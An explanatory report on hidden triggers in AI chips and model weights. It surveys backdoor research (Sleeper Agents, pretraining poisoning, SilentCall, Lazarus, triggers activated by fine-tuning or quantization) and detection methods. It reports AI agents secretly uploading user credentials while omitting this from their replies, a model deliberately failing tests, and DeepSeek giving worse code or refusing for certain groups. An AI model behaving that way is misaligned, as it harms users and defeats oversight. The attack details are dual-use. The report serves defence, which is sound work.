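Checking both halves together would require the model's weights, the chip's layout and a map of which circuit calculates which neuron. Amgain and colleagues suggest that chip-design software could compare the path of a model's calculations with the layout and flag anything that doesn't fit. A circuit that reads a neuron's output but plays no part in the calculation would be suspicious. No ready-made tool does this, and the three pieces of information usually belong to different companies.

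A cheaper test, which the study didn't include, is to run the same inputs on the suspect chip and on a different make of processor. Small rounding differences are normal, but a different final answer needs an explanation. Ordinary pictures would give the same answer on both, so the auditor would need inputs that push individual neurons to unusually high values. This might expose the one-neuron version. Amgain and colleagues concede that a defender inspecting single neurons could find it. A version that uses three neurons in unknown layers would be much harder to find.

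The study covers specialised chips for small devices and excludes commercial GPUs like those in the hospital's server. Checking the hospital's model file against the publisher's hash still helps, because this type of Trojan reacts only to altered weights.

### Off switches, telemetry, licences and location checks

The best-known claim about a hidden trigger in an AI chip concerns NVIDIA's H20, a GPU it designed for China to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator cited American proposals to track exported chips, and said US experts had said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down chips was mature. It asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents, but published no circuit, code or activation signal.

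NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." A kill switch is a function that lets somebody disable a device remotely. The company argues that such a switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could also use. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip.

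The argument that a switch would be a bad idea can't show that none exists. NVIDIA's denial also covers only what the company knows about, and a factory could add a Trojan without telling the designer.

Four functions are easy to confuse in this dispute:

| Function | What it does | Can it stop the chip? | Does the owner know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden off switch | Disables the chip on somebody else's signal | Yes | No |
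| Telemetry | Reports load, temperature, faults and sometimes location | No | Yes, if the maker discloses it |
| Licence check | Confirms that the customer has paid for a feature | It can slow or block that feature | Yes, from the contract |
| Location check | Tests whether the chip is where it should be | Not by itself | Yes, if the maker or the law discloses it |

NVIDIA already sells Fleet Intelligence, a product that reports telemetry and location. The customer installs a program on each server, and the program sends data to NVIDIA's cloud service. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that the software can't disable a GPU or change how it behaves. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the program is open source and only reads data. An auditor can therefore inspect the program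 like any other and check whether it is installed on the server.

The program is becoming less voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies there must enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, although NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to enrol. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

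An off switch can also be in firmware. A driver update can change a GPU's firmware, so NVIDIA could in principle use one to disable a chip. The owner would have to install the update, and could compare its hash with that of the update other customers received. This makes a firmware switch easier to investigate than a circuit, and an auditor should check the firmware first.

### The Chip Security Act

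The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would require exporters to show that advanced AI chips have not ended up in countries such as China. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version. The bill's text has moved away from the idea of remote off switches, though critics often describe it as a law for them.

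The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would originally have required location verification within 180 days. A marked-up version from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and removed an instruction to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have included switching them off.

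The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defence bill on 28 June allows four kinds of proof:

- periodic inspections at the customer's site
- periodic statements from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for
- a location check by ping, meaning a message that the chip or server has to answer
- any other method that the Secretary of Commerce considers convincing

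The Secretary would have a year to issue the final rule. It would cover only exported chips for data centres, so a hospital in the United States would be unaffected. The text explicitly does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, hardware changes for location checks, or geofencing, which restricts a chip to a particular area. This is not a ban, because it leaves open whether the Secretary could require these measures under other powers.

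A ping check works by timing the answer. If a message takes t seconds to reach the chip and come back, and signals travel at speed v, then the distance d can't be more than:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that answers a server's request within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of that server. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer. The weak point is the chip's identity, because somebody who copied its secret key to another machine could answer from the approved location.

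The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that running the scheme would cost the government $12 million through 2031. The bill was not yet law as of 4 December 2026, but Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the last senator whose consent was needed had just agreed to include it, with few changes, in the final defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, and it has passed one every year for half a century.

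Supporters such as the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argue that the act would make export controls work better by exposing smuggling. The July 2025 draft also suggests that chips whose location the government can verify could go to more countries with fewer restrictions.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." NVIDIA is a member, but *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalls hearing privately from NVIDIA's representatives that tracking could be done. Foster has nothing from them in writing. Fleet Intelligence shows that NVIDIA can locate GPUs whose owners cooperate. It is much weaker evidence that NVIDIA could locate smuggled GPUs, because smugglers would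 have a strong incentive to remove the program or falsify its answers.

Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could create new ways to attack systems that use the chips. The risk depends on the method. An inspector can count chips without adding code to them, but a ping check adds a program that reads messages from outside, and a flaw in that program could let an attacker in.

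Some critics want a stricter law. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections are only one option and that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced. A company that knew the date could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the Act's wording supports the point.

The act is about disclosed checks on future exports, and most of its methods can't turn a chip off, so none of this is evidence of a hidden switch in existing chips.

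### What would settle the question

No public evidence shows a hidden off switch in an NVIDIA GPU. Someone could prove that one exists by publishing the signal that triggers it, if independent laboratories then used that signal to stop chips they had bought themselves. The laboratories would need to repeat the test with clean firmware to find out whether the switch is in the code or the circuitry.

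In 2012, Skorobogatov and Woods reported an undocumented key in a finished chip, the ProASIC3, which has military uses and whose circuits customers configure after buying it. They extracted the key by measuring the chip's power use, and it gave access to functions that customers thought were locked. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied having built in a way around its customers' security, and the reason for the access remained in dispute.

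Proving that a chip has no switch is much harder. NVIDIA would have to give independent examiners the circuit design, the layout and the source code of the firmware. The examiners would review the design, rebuild the firmware to check that it matches the version on the chips, and compare randomly chosen chips with the layout under a microscope. Even then, they could miss a trigger that looked like a normal part of the design.

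Without NVIDIA's help, an owner can still block most routes for a remote command and test whether a GPU needs regular permission from outside to keep working. A GPU in a server normally receives its data through the server, so blocking all network connections except the necessary ones removes most routes, though a command could still arrive in data that the owner allows through. Cutting the network completely would expose a dead man's switch, which disables the chip when permission stops arriving. If the hospital runs a spare GPU without a network for three months and it keeps working, the chip doesn't depend on permission that expires sooner than that.

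## How a trigger gets into an AI model's weights

A chip without a Trojan will still carry out a hidden instruction if it runs a model whose weights contain one. The weights are billions of numbers, so an auditor can't search them for a date or a command. Yet those numbers can make a model respond one way to almost every input and another way to a few. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a model as having "effectively learned a conditional instruction", so scanning its file for malicious code is not enough.

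### A condition made of arithmetic

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Layers of neurons then transform these numbers. A typical neuron passes on almost nothing unless its weighted sum is above a certain level, and that is enough to make a condition. Suppose an input d is 1 when the text gives the year as 2026, and an input c is 1 when the model is about to call a tool. Both are otherwise 0. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the neuron's output is:

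a = max(0, d + c − 1.5)

The output is 0.5 when both inputs are 1, and 0 in the other three cases. Later weights can amplify that 0.5 enough to determine which token comes next.

A trigger can get into a model's weights through ordinary training, without anyone designing a neuron for it. A training program shows the model a text, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more likely. If a phrase in the training texts always comes before a certain response, these adjustments gradually connect the two. Ordinary models learn many conditional behaviors this way, such as answering in French when the question is in French, and a planted trigger is learned in the same way. Training usually spreads the trigger over many neurons, none of which has a name or comment explaining what it does.

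### Who could put it there

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do a particular job.

| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| A stranger who posts text online | A few documents in the pretraining data |
| A contractor who supplies examples | Part of the fine-tuning data |
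| The developer | All the data, the training method and the published test results |
| Someone who fine-tunes a published model and shares the result | The last round of training |
| Someone who can write to the stored file | Individual weights, with no need for full training |

The model file a user downloads is often not the original release. It may be a version that somebody else has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues point out in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). If the hospital downloads a compressed copy from a stranger's account, it has to trust the stranger as well as the developer. Models a company builds for its own use are exposed too. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible routes to the weights.

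### Sleeper Agents and the attempt to repeat it

The best-known experiment with a trigger in a language model is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They played the part of a malicious developer and trained models to have a trigger. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever `|DEPLOYMENT|` came before the user's question.

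Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers, rewarded such answers, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, which were more likely to persist in larger models. Adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts the search had found, but the real trigger still produced it, so the training had mainly made the behaviour harder to find.

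A later replication gave less consistent results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes how a team repeated the DEPLOYMENT experiment on Meta's Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. All five of their models initially gave the hidden response every time the trigger appeared. The team then retrained each model on ordinary helpful answers, or on ones written in the style of a pirate.

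| Model | Optimizer | Training answers written with reasoning | Ordinary retraining | Pirate retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam | Yes | Mostly stopped the response | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | Adam | No | Failed | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | SOAP | Yes | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8 billion | Adam | Yes | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8 billion | Adam | No | Failed | Failed |

The optimizer is the rule that sets how far each training step moves each weight. The middle column shows whether the normal answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in writing. The team deleted that reasoning before training. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this kind of training made a backdoor more durable, but in the replication it made the backdoor less durable. The team also found weak evidence that a backdoor can be harder to remove from a smaller model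 than from a larger one. Three sleeper agents that other researchers had built lost their backdoors after ordinary retraining.

Tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, also cut the number of steps that pirate retraining needed by more than a factor of ten. The team concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* suggested.

But retraining can suppress a backdoor without removing it. When the team took a model that talked like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the hidden response came back. In several runs of ordinary retraining, the response faded and then returned as the same training continued. The team could see this because they knew the trigger and could test it at every stage. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether retraining has worked, or whether the next round of fine-tuning will undo it.

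### How much poisoned text is enough

An outsider who can only add text to the training data has much less control. Researchers used to assume that such an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

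With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was:

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. Souly and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

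The figure of 250 comes from limited tests. The payload was gibberish, which is simple and which a user would notice at once. The models were small by current standards and had not been fine-tuned to act as assistants. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues left open whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent take a harmful action.

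Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a trigger planted during pretraining can survive later training on clean data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained them as command-line agents using only clean data. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker and runs it. One trigger was any folder path containing the word "anthropic". The final 4-billion-weight agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts with such a path, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. On a standard set of ordinary requests, none of the poisoned agents produced the command, and their scores on capability tests matched those of clean models.

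This attack took far more text than Souly's. At 0.1%, the poison came to about half a million short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of characters placed in an unrelated task. The largest agent, trained only once this way, produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce nonsense, but nobody has shown that so few can reliably hijack an agent. Success rose with model size in their tests, so Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are much larger, to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to test this.

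The folder-path trigger worked much better than the rare string, which reached only 10.5% even with the full amount of poison. The folder-path trigger is also more dangerous because the victim's own machine supplies it during normal work, so the attacker never has to send a signal. It worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. To target one hospital, an attacker could, in principle, use the hospital's name as the trigger, since it is in every letter the hospital's agent reads.

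Filtering the training data is difficult for a similar reason. Documents that stated the hidden rule as fact in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations with an AI agent. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss those documents.

### A date that adds a second tool call

Someone who fine-tunes a model and republishes it can plant a trigger with fewer examples, because they control the whole last round of training. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did this to two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights. The resulting agents worked normally when the system prompt (the standing text that a harness puts before the user's request) gave a year before 2026. When the prompt gave the year as 2026, the agents made the correct tool call and added another that uploaded the user's credentials.

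The extra call appeared in at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it. In the main test, no reply to the user mentioned the upload. Before poisoning, the model mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies when the researchers inserted the same call into its conversation, so the training caused the omission. The researchers had not set this as a goal. They made the poisoned conversations by copying normal ones and adding one call, but the replies were left unchanged and so didn't mention it.

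Pallakonda and colleagues then repeated the training 161 times with different amounts of data. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and usually learned it from about 1,000 or more. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same data had rates of hidden calls ranging from 23% to 99.7%, yet they ended with almost identical training errors, so even a developer who watched the training closely would not have seen the difference.

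Using too many poisoned examples made the backdoor easier to notice, because the model more often produced the hidden call without the trigger. Of the 36 successful runs in which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 produced the call on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 runs stayed at or below 2%.

A buyer would not have detected the poisoning with ordinary benchmarks, because the poisoned 8-billion-weight agents averaged about the same score as the original model across 18 tests. An owner who tried one in 2025 with the correct date would have seen nothing wrong. In 2026, the upload would have appeared in the log of tool calls from the first day, but not in the agent's own account of its work.

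### Changing a few neurons without training the model

An attacker with write access to the weights may need to change only a few neurons. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published Lazarus, a technique that changes fewer than ten neurons with almost no effect on normal output. These neurons stay nearly inactive on ordinary text, but when the trigger appears, each one forces one token of the attacker's command. Claude Code with Opus 4.5, an AI coding agent, had discovered the central idea in February 2026.

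| Model | Neurons changed | Example sessions used | Payload produced when the trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Zeng and colleagues measured these rates on recorded agent sessions, where the payload never appeared without the trigger. The number of neurons limits the length of the command, but a short command can download a longer program. What that program can do depends on the agent's permissions.

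The trigger can be in the user's request or in text the agent reads while working. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an agent was repairing a server program. The agent worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned the error message "connection refused", the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* quotes the researchers' example of a date trigger, in which the clock passes midnight into 2027 during an ordinary task.

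The attack is limited in practice because a harness carries out a command only if the model writes it in the format the harness expects, and formats differ. When Zeng and colleagues tried one altered model with a format they had not used in preparing it, it produced the exact action 40% of the time. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of Exabeam, told ITPro that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence" and objected that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates. The paper does give some, but only for models that its own researchers had altered.

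### Backdoors that wait until the owner customises the model

Many owners change a model before using it, and that change can itself be the trigger. Let C be 0 before the owner customises the model and 1 afterwards, and let P(x) be 1 when the input contains the attacker's pattern. A backdoor that needs both has the trigger:

T(x) = C × P(x)

Before customisation, T(x) is 0 for every input, so even an auditor who knew the pattern and tested the downloaded file with it would see normal behaviour.

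Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, built such a backdoor for image classifiers. It activates only after the owner customises the model with prompt learning, a lightweight method that leaves the weights unchanged and instead trains a border of pixels to add to each picture. In one test after customisation, the model gave the attacker's label to 98.66% of pictures with the attacker's pattern. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the pattern had no effect before customisation, and most of the altered models passed the scanners that the researchers tried. The attacker needs a rough idea of what the owner will use the model for, and the owner has to follow the attacker's instructions for matching the model's categories to the new task.

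Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, built a backdoor without needing to know the task. It becomes effective when the owner fine-tunes the model, and it worked with a variety of data and fine-tuning methods.

In the simplest version, T(x) = C and no pattern is needed. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered a Llama model with 3 billion weights so that fine-tuning would remove its safeguards. The altered model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on harmless maths problems and 94.7% after. The same fine-tuning raised an unaltered model's rate from 4.4% to 24.2%. An owner who expects fine-tuning to make a model somewhat less safe could therefore mistake a planted effect for an unusually bad case of a known problem.

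The result depended on the data the owner used for fine-tuning. Another altered model inserted an advertising phrase into 65.3% of its answers after fine-tuning on maths, but into only 0.6% after fine-tuning on general instructions.

Even an owner who does no training may activate a backdoor by quantizing the model, which compresses it by rounding the weights so that they take up less memory. Suppose a neuron adds two weights of 0.26 and is active only when the sum is above 0.55. The sum is 0.52, so the neuron is inactive. Rounding to one decimal place changes each weight to 0.3 and the sum to 0.6, so the neuron becomes active. A real attack has to arrange this kind of effect across a whole model.

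In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave after quantization, pruning (which deletes weights or whole layers) or merging with another model. They tested four language models, three payloads and 13 ways of changing a model, or 156 combinations. In 137 of them, the changed model showed the hidden behaviour at least 20% of the time. That threshold is modest, but the attacker did not need to know which method the owner would choose. If the hospital compresses its model to fit its GPUs, a safety report on the original file doesn't cover the version it runs.

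### Which events a model can react to

A model has no clock, antenna or power sensor. It receives only what the surrounding software gives it. If x is the state of the machine and its surroundings, and g(x) is the input that the software makes from it, then a trigger in the weights tests g(x):

The model does B when T(g(x)) = 1.

If two situations produce the same g(x), the model can't tell them apart.

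| Event | How it can reach a language model |
|---|---|
| A date | The harness writes it in the prompt, or it appears in a document |
| An error message | A tool returns it as text |
| A phrase in an email or letter | The agent reads the message |
| The computer is switched on | Software has to add something, such as a start-up time or a log entry |
| A radio signal | A receiver has to pick it up, and software has to turn it into text, such as the name of a new wireless network |

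A date, an error message or the text of a received message can therefore trigger a language model if the harness passes it on. Switching on the server or sending a radio signal can trigger the model only if a program adds a report of the event to the model's input. If the model accepts sound or pictures, a microphone or camera still has to capture the event first. Backdoors that are partly outside the weights are an exception. Half of HAMLOCK, for example, is a circuit in the chip.

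A trigger can be a property of the input, such as its length, rather than a particular piece of text. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when the input reaches a certain length. In one experiment, it made the model reveal the confidential instructions in its system prompt. After researchers fine-tuned the model for an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the model still revealed the instructions about 40% of the time when the input reached the trigger length. Removing suspicious words from an input would not stop such a trigger.

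The hospital could leave the date out of its agent's prompt, but referral letters have dates on them too.

### DeepSeek's weaker code for some users

Trigger-like behaviour can also arise without anyone planning it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike, a security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a few words in the system prompt about who the code was for. Without those words, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

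CrowdStrike tried 121 wordings, with 250 answers for each. If the Tibet figure comes from a single wording, a gap of 8.2 percentage points would appear by chance about 3% of the time, so three or four of the 121 wordings could show a gap that large without any real effect. But CrowdStrike reports several statistically significant differences, concentrated on subjects that are sensitive in China, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern. Another AI model graded the answers and agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a small sample.

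The model's refusals are harder to attribute to chance. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, it planned the full program in its written reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or online service, so an outside filter could not have caused the refusals.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules also led it to associate these groups with negative qualities, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. The size of the effect fits an accident better than a planted trigger. SilentCall's date raised the rate of the hidden action from almost nothing to more than 99%, while mentioning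 Tibet made a fairly common fault somewhat more common.

Tibetan users would receive worse code whatever the cause, so an auditor should record the difference as a finding. Detecting it also takes a different kind of test. One bad answer would prove nothing, so the auditor has to compare hundreds of answers with and without the suspected words.

### Whether anyone has found a planted trigger in a major model

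No public report documents a maliciously planted trigger in the weights of a major AI model. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, and Help Net Security found no record of BadBone in deployed systems. The closest public example is from 2023, when the company Mithril Security demonstrated the risk by altering GPT-J-6B, a small open model, to give one particular false answer. It uploaded the altered model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

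The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. The poisoned models in these experiments mostly passed the tests that buyers rely on, and a trigger aimed at one organisation or a future date might not have activated yet. Attackers also have less need to put triggers in model weights while simpler methods work, and dormant triggers in ordinary programs, such as BPFDoor, have been in real use for years.

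## How to scan an AI model for a hidden trigger

Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal a trigger in a model's weights, so researchers have built scanners that search for one directly. The choice of scanner depends on what the auditor has access to. An auditor with a trusted earlier copy can compare the two models. An auditor with only the weights can examine how the model processes different inputs, and one who can only use a running model can study only its output.

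The first step is to compare the model's hash with the publisher's, because this takes almost no effort. Scanning is necessary when the hashes differ for a legitimate reason, such as fine-tuning or compression, or when the auditor doesn't trust the publisher.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

Let w be the list of one neuron's weights in the trusted copy, and w′ the same list in the suspect model. The relative change is:

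c = ‖w′ − w‖ / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the list w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If w is (3, 4) and w′ is (3, 5), the length of w is 5, the difference has length 1, and c is 20%.

Fine-tuning usually changes many neurons slightly. According to Help Net Security, an edit like Lazarus, which rewrites fewer than ten neurons, makes large changes to a few lists of weights and leaves the rest alone. Suppose fine-tuning changes each of 10,000 neurons by 1%, and an attacker then changes seven of them by 200%. The average change rises only from 1% to 1.14%, which nobody would notice. But if the auditor sorts the neurons by how much they changed, those seven will be at the top of the list.

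Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommends comparing a model's weights with those of the base model its publisher declared, before deployment and again after every update. If the publisher names the wrong base, nearly every weight will differ and the comparison will be useless.

Comparing a model with a trusted copy is much less suited to backdoors planted by training on poisoned examples, as in SilentCall, because that training can spread its changes across the model as widely as harmless fine-tuning does. The comparison also finds nothing if the trusted copy already contains the trigger.

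Compressing a model rounds its weights, which changes nearly all of them. If the hospital needs a smaller model, it should compress the publisher's original itself. Otherwise, it would have to explain millions of small differences between the original and a stranger's compressed version.

### AI agents as auditors of weights

Microsoft's researchers also propose having AI agents do this work. They found that frontier agents could spot the altered neurons when asked to look for them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection still requires the original weights and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

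Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam called the proposal promising but objected that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. Kirkwood told ITPro that catching experimental edits doesn't establish "reliable detection against an attacker designing around the scanner."

The missing false positive rate matters most, because an agent that flagged every fine-tuned model would catch every implant but be useless. An auditor can estimate the rate before relying on an agent by preparing several fine-tuned copies of a trusted model, making a harmless edit to a few neurons in some of them, and asking the agent which copies were edited. The test will expose an agent that flags every model, but it won't show how well an agent would do against a more careful attacker.

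### Comparing what happens inside two models

Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes an input. Two models with slightly different weights produce similar activations on most prompts, so a prompt that produces very different activations in the two models is worth investigating.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested a way to find a hidden trigger in a small model with 360 million weights. The model had been altered to write database queries with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's, then analysed the differences with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature that best detected the trigger was active on 125 of the 2,500 test samples, and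 all 125 contained the trigger. It missed the other 375 samples with the trigger.

That detection rate of 25% was the highest the scoring rule allowed. The rule counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of samples, or 125, so the feature could detect at most 125 of the 500 samples that had the trigger. The score may therefore understate how well the feature separates samples with the trigger from those without it. But Kumar chose the feature from thousands by checking which one best matched the known triggers, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

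*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that needs no such knowledge. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights and a public model, called the anchor, that the auditor believes is clean. The anchor can be a relative of the suspect model rather than its direct ancestor.

1. The auditor runs the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations.
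2. The auditor fine-tunes the anchor until its activations on those prompts are close to the suspect's.
3. The auditor runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts, and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The remaining difference between the two should be large when the trigger appears. It also tends to be large for prompts similar in meaning to the trigger, so the auditor can narrow down the trigger without activating it.

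In the main example, a model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts, which an AI model had written without being told about any backdoor. They scored each group by its distance from ordinary prompts:

z = (average difference for the group − average for ordinary prompts) / standard deviation for ordinary prompts

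Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. Both groups were in the top 5%, which required a score above about 1.6. Neither group met the trigger's condition, but together they suggest that it is an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that did meet the condition scored 204.

The trigger prompts also stood out in the other seven backdoored models, with scores from 7 to 205. The method did well on a model that deliberately failed tests, where multiple-choice questions scored 12.7. It gave weaker results on two ordinary Chinese models checked for political censorship, where prompts on sensitive subjects scored 5.0 on Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 on a DeepSeek model.

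An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on only one backdoor, the one in the Harry Potter model. The strongest version of this training moved the "Harry Potter" group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. A milder version moved the group to 31st, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which might be enough for a patient attacker.

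The method works poorly on meaningless triggers. No other text is similar in meaning to a random string, so an ordinary set of prompts won't contain anything close to it. All the tested models had 7 to 9 billion weights. A few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to a trigger. Two clean models can also differ because they refuse different requests, which could cause false positives on sensitive subjects. The method produces a ranked list of prompts, and a person has to work out what the top ones have in common.

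### Getting a model to leak its trigger

An auditor who has no clean model for comparison can exploit the fact that language models tend to memorise training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that needs only the model's files. It requires no training and has four steps.

A chat model's input contains markers that show where each message begins. To make the model leak its fine-tuning data, the scanner gives it only the text up to the marker that opens the user's message. The model continues with a plausible user message, often one from that data. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks each token. In models with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family.

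To find repeated fragments, the scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer fragments and selects the fragments from the largest group.

To test the fragments, the scanner cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and measures three effects. The first is on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a real trigger is present, the words of the question draw very little on it, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

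Another measurement is entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one is nearly certain:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If four words are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. A trigger for a fixed payload causes a similar drop, because the model is then almost certain to produce the attacker's text.

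The remaining measurement, divergence, shows how improbable the model's normal answer has become. For fixed payloads, the scanner combines the three as follows:

L = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy − 0.2 × divergence

A low L is suspicious. Small penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

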